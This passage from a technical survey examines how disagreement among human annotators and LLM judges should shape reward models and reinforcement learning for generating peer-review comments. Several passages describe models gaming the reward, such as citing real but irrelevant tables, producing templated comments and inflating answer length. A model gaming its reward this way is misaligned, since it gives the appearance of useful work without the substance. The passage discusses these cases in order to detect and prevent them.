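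If disagreement reflects real differences between readers, a model can learn from it. Suppose two of three annotators find comment A more actionable than comment B. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to learn from comparisons, gives the probability of preferring A as σ(r_A − r_B), where r is a comment's reward and σ is the logistic function. If a researcher records only that A won, training can keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the rewards. Recording the vote share of two thirds prevents this, because the loss is then lowest at a gap of log 2, or about 0.69.

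*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models trained on majority labels with ones trained on vote shares, using four datasets of general model answers. Neither method was always more accurate. On one dataset, the majority-label model scored higher on one benchmark (75.9% against 71.7%) and lower on another (57.1% against 59.3%). The two were about equally good at picking the best of several answers. In reinforcement learning, however, the model trained against majority labels soon got worse under a misleading reward, while the one trained against vote shares did not. This test used reward models from a single dataset, and its "gold" scores came from another reward model rather than from people.

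A vote share still mixes up two situations, since a close vote can mean that the comments are nearly equal or that readers disagree strongly about them. A reward model can represent both by predicting a mean r and a standard deviation s for each comment:

P(A preferred) = Φ[(r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every r and s leaves the probability unchanged, so comparisons alone can't determine them. Fang, Han and colleagues solve this with two extra labels that record whether an answer is above a low and a high threshold of quality. With these labels, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 78.7% to as much as 83.8% for one dataset. Stronger models supplied the extra labels, so part of the gain may come from their additional knowledge. For review comments, RevUtil's scores could provide the thresholds, for example "at least 2" and "at least 4".

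Even a mean and a standard deviation can fail to show why annotators disagree. Eight annotators who give four 2s and four 4s have the same mean and variance as eight who give one 1, six 3s and one 5. On the actionability scale, the first group is divided over whether an implied action is concrete, while most of the second group agree. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports that human ratings often form clusters or opposite camps, and trains a model to predict the whole distribution. The model's predictions had more separate peaks where people disagreed more.

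An LLM judge predicts the spread of human labels better when asked to state it directly than when run many times. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) found this in 120 controlled settings, but also found that repeated sampling was better for predicting the majority label.

All these methods need more labels than most review datasets contain. If three annotators label each comment, a reading that one person in five would choose will be missing from the labels for about half the comments it applies to.

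### Penalties for disagreement

A more cautious approach lowers the reward when the judges differ or a reward model is unsure. Fang, Han and colleagues replaced the predicted mean with a low quantile of the predicted distribution. At the 10% quantile, a comment with a mean of 4.0 and a standard deviation of 1.0 gets 4.0 − 1.28 × 1.0 = 2.7, while one with a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation of 0.3 gets 3.2, so it ranks higher. In their tests, selecting answers by lower quantiles gave better answers.

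Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. Neither a penalty for disagreement nor any other weighting clearly beat a plain average. Five judges did slightly better than one, choosing correctly 2.8 percentage points more often, though only 41% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32.

A penalty for disagreement between judges could favour template review comments. Every judge may give a stock request for an ablation study a 5, so it would lose nothing, while a careful comment on an unusual flaw would lose points if one judge did not understand it.

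In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested both weighting and dropping in reinforcement learning. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with pairs of judge models scoring answers against written criteria. Each judge's weight is 1 / (1 + V), where V is the variance of its score, calculated from the probabilities it assigns to each possible score. A judge split evenly between 3 and 5 has an average of 4, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. If the other judge is certain of a 2, its weight is 1 and the reward is (0.5 × 4 + 1 × 2) / 1.5, or about 2.7, compared with an unweighted average of 3.

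To drop an answer on which the judges differed too much, they replaced its reward with the average reward of the other answers in its group, which makes its advantage in GRPO zero.

| Training reward | Score on medical questions |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 alone | 0.338 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 0.339 |
| DeepSeek and Gemini, plain average | 0.307 |
| DeepSeek and Gemini, disputed answers dropped | 0.347 |
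| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, weighted, disputed answers dropped | 0.364 |

Dropping disputed answers beat the best single judge, but plain averaging and weighting did not. GPT-4o-mini also graded these results, though a judge from another model family ranked the same method first. The advantage was much smaller on science questions (0.412 against 0.406) and not statistically significant.

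The choice of threshold mattered a great deal. On a subset of 1,000 medical questions, dropping the most disputed 5% of answers raised the score from 0.314 to 0.330, but dropping 2% lowered it to 0.273 and dropping 9% lowered it to 0.301. There is no obvious reason why dropping 2% would hurt when dropping 5% helps. Chance differences between training runs may explain much of this pattern, and the published intervals don't account for them because they cover only the choice of questions. The subset also overlaps with the main test, so the main result may be somewhat optimistic.

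One objection to dropping disputed cases is that it leaves only the easy ones. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their filter could remove answers where one judge has correctly found a problem that the other missed. Suppose two judges score four review comments. They agree on 5, 3 and 4 for the first three, but one gives the last comment a 5 and the other gives it a 2 because the baseline the reviewer asks for is already in Table 4. With plain averages, the last comment gets 3.5 and an advantage of −0.51, so training discourages it slightly. If the researchers drop it, its advantage is 0 and training doesn't discourage it at all.

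Dropping disputed comments from a dataset does more lasting damage. Annotators gave three different scores for verifiability to 28% of RevUtil's comments, and if those were dropped, a judge would be neither trained nor tested on the cases that people find difficult. A safer compromise is to drop disputed outputs from training updates, send a sample of them to experts, and keep all disputed comments in the test set.

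### Uncertainty when choosing a review

*Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* applies decision theory to review writing without any further training of the model that writes the reviews. The model writes 64 reviews of a paper, and a judge rates how useful each would be under every overall score the paper might deserve. The Bayes rule picks the review y with the highest expected usefulness:

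Σ u(y, ω) p(ω | x)

Here x is the paper, ω is a possible overall score, p is its estimated probability and u is the judge's rating. A more cautious rule is to form a set of plausible scores, intended to include the right one about 95% of the time, then pick the review that does best under the least favourable score in the set.

A separate reward model from *Reward Modeling for Scientific Writing Evaluation* scored the chosen reviews from 1 to 4. These are the results for actionability:

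| Model and papers | Random review | Bayes rule | Worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, ICLR | 1.99 | 2.13 | 2.04 |
| Mistral, ICLR | 1.92 | 2.26 | 2.13 |
| Qwen3, NLPEER (a second set of papers) | 1.48 | 1.55 | 1.35 |

The Bayes rule helped every time, while the worst-case rule was less dependable and did worse as the number of candidate reviews grew. In a parallel test on tutoring, the worst-case rule chose generic replies.

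Much of the gain may come just from picking the best of 64 reviews, since the study doesn't compare its method with one that ignores the paper's overall score. The model that predicted this score was right only about a third of the time. Using a model that could see the human reviews raised accuracy to 58.6% on the ICLR papers, but the chosen reviews were not significantly better.

The uncertainty in this study is about the paper's overall score, not the labels for comments. But the same rule would work if ω stood for different readers. It would then favour a comment that both a doctoral student and a specialist could act on, provided someone had measured how such readers differ.

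### Checks on validity

A program can check whether the section, table or baseline that a comment mentions exists, but a judge or an expert still has to decide whether it supports the criticism. For the comment about Table 4, they would need to see the table, identify its baselines and look for a stronger one elsewhere in the paper, perhaps in an appendix. If the reward checks only that the cited item exists, a model can learn to cite real tables that have nothing to do with its criticism.

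A failed check should remove the reward entirely. If it subtracts only one point, a templated comment that would have scored 5 still gets a 4 and outranks a careful comment that scored 3.

Tests of such checks need to include sound criticisms as well as unfounded ones, because a system that rejects every criticism never accepts a false one. *ActReview* reports that its own model declined to criticise in 78.3% of the unsupported cases and answered in 95.4% of the supported ones. Youden's J, the rate of answering in supported cases minus the rate in unsupported ones, is therefore 0.954 − 0.217, or about 0.74.

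Human labels collected before training become outdated as the model's comments change. Wang and colleagues define reward hacking as a rise in the judge's average bias during training. A team can estimate that rise by having people score new comments at several points during training and tracking the average gap between the judge's scores and the human scores.

The sample should include many comments with high rewards, since comments that successfully game the reward will be among them. With 100 comments, an acceptance rate of 80% has a margin of error of about ±8 points, which is small enough to detect a large drop but not a gradual change. Afrin and Shihab estimate that their formal guarantee would need about 100,000 pairs of outputs to be informative.

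The judge used for evaluation should differ from the one used for training. It should also differ from the models underlying the rival systems, as it did in Fang and colleagues' tests of ProReviewer. Kohli's results suggest that even models from different companies share many errors, so using a second judge reveals only the errors specific to the first.

Length is also worth tracking, because it is easy to measure and many judges give longer answers higher scores. When Liu and colleagues trained with GPT-OSS-120B, the judge that also supplied ProReviewer's reward, the average answer grew from 1,610 to 4,742 characters. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, a length penalty cut the average from 3,869 to 1,815 characters, and the score rose slightly.

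### Figures to report before using labels as a reward

A paper that turns these labels into a reward should report agreement for each label separately. An average over actionability and grounding can hide a label on which annotators barely agree. Readers also need the number of annotators, an uncertainty interval for each agreement coefficient, the full table of paired scores and the share of comments left out. With the paired scores, they can tell whether a low coefficient comes from skewed labels or careless annotators, and calculate whichever coefficient they prefer.

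The second figure is agreement on comments written by the model being trained, measured before and after training. Researchers often reuse a coefficient measured on other comments. For example, Kuznetsov and colleagues cite kappas of 0.51 and 0.53 for their automatic scorer, which come from RevUtil's itemised weaknesses, but also applied the scorer to reviews without bullet points and to other sections. Comments written by a model being trained may differ from RevUtil's much more than those texts do.

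The third is agreement among outputs for the same paper, since GRPO compares only those. Suppose three quarters of the variation in comment quality lies between papers and one quarter within them. A judge that gave every comment its paper's average quality would have a correlation of 0.87 with true quality but would be useless for choosing between comments on one paper. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2026 audit by Landesberg in which a judge chose among four answers to each of 5,000 prompts, and its overall correlation badly overstated how well it chose.

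Researchers could measure how well annotators agree on comments about the same paper by subtracting each paper's average from its scores before calculating reliability. They could also report how often the judge and the human majority prefer the same comment in a pair. Three annotators who each scored eight comments on each of 50 papers would produce 1,200 scores for each label, compared with 4,290 in RevUtil.
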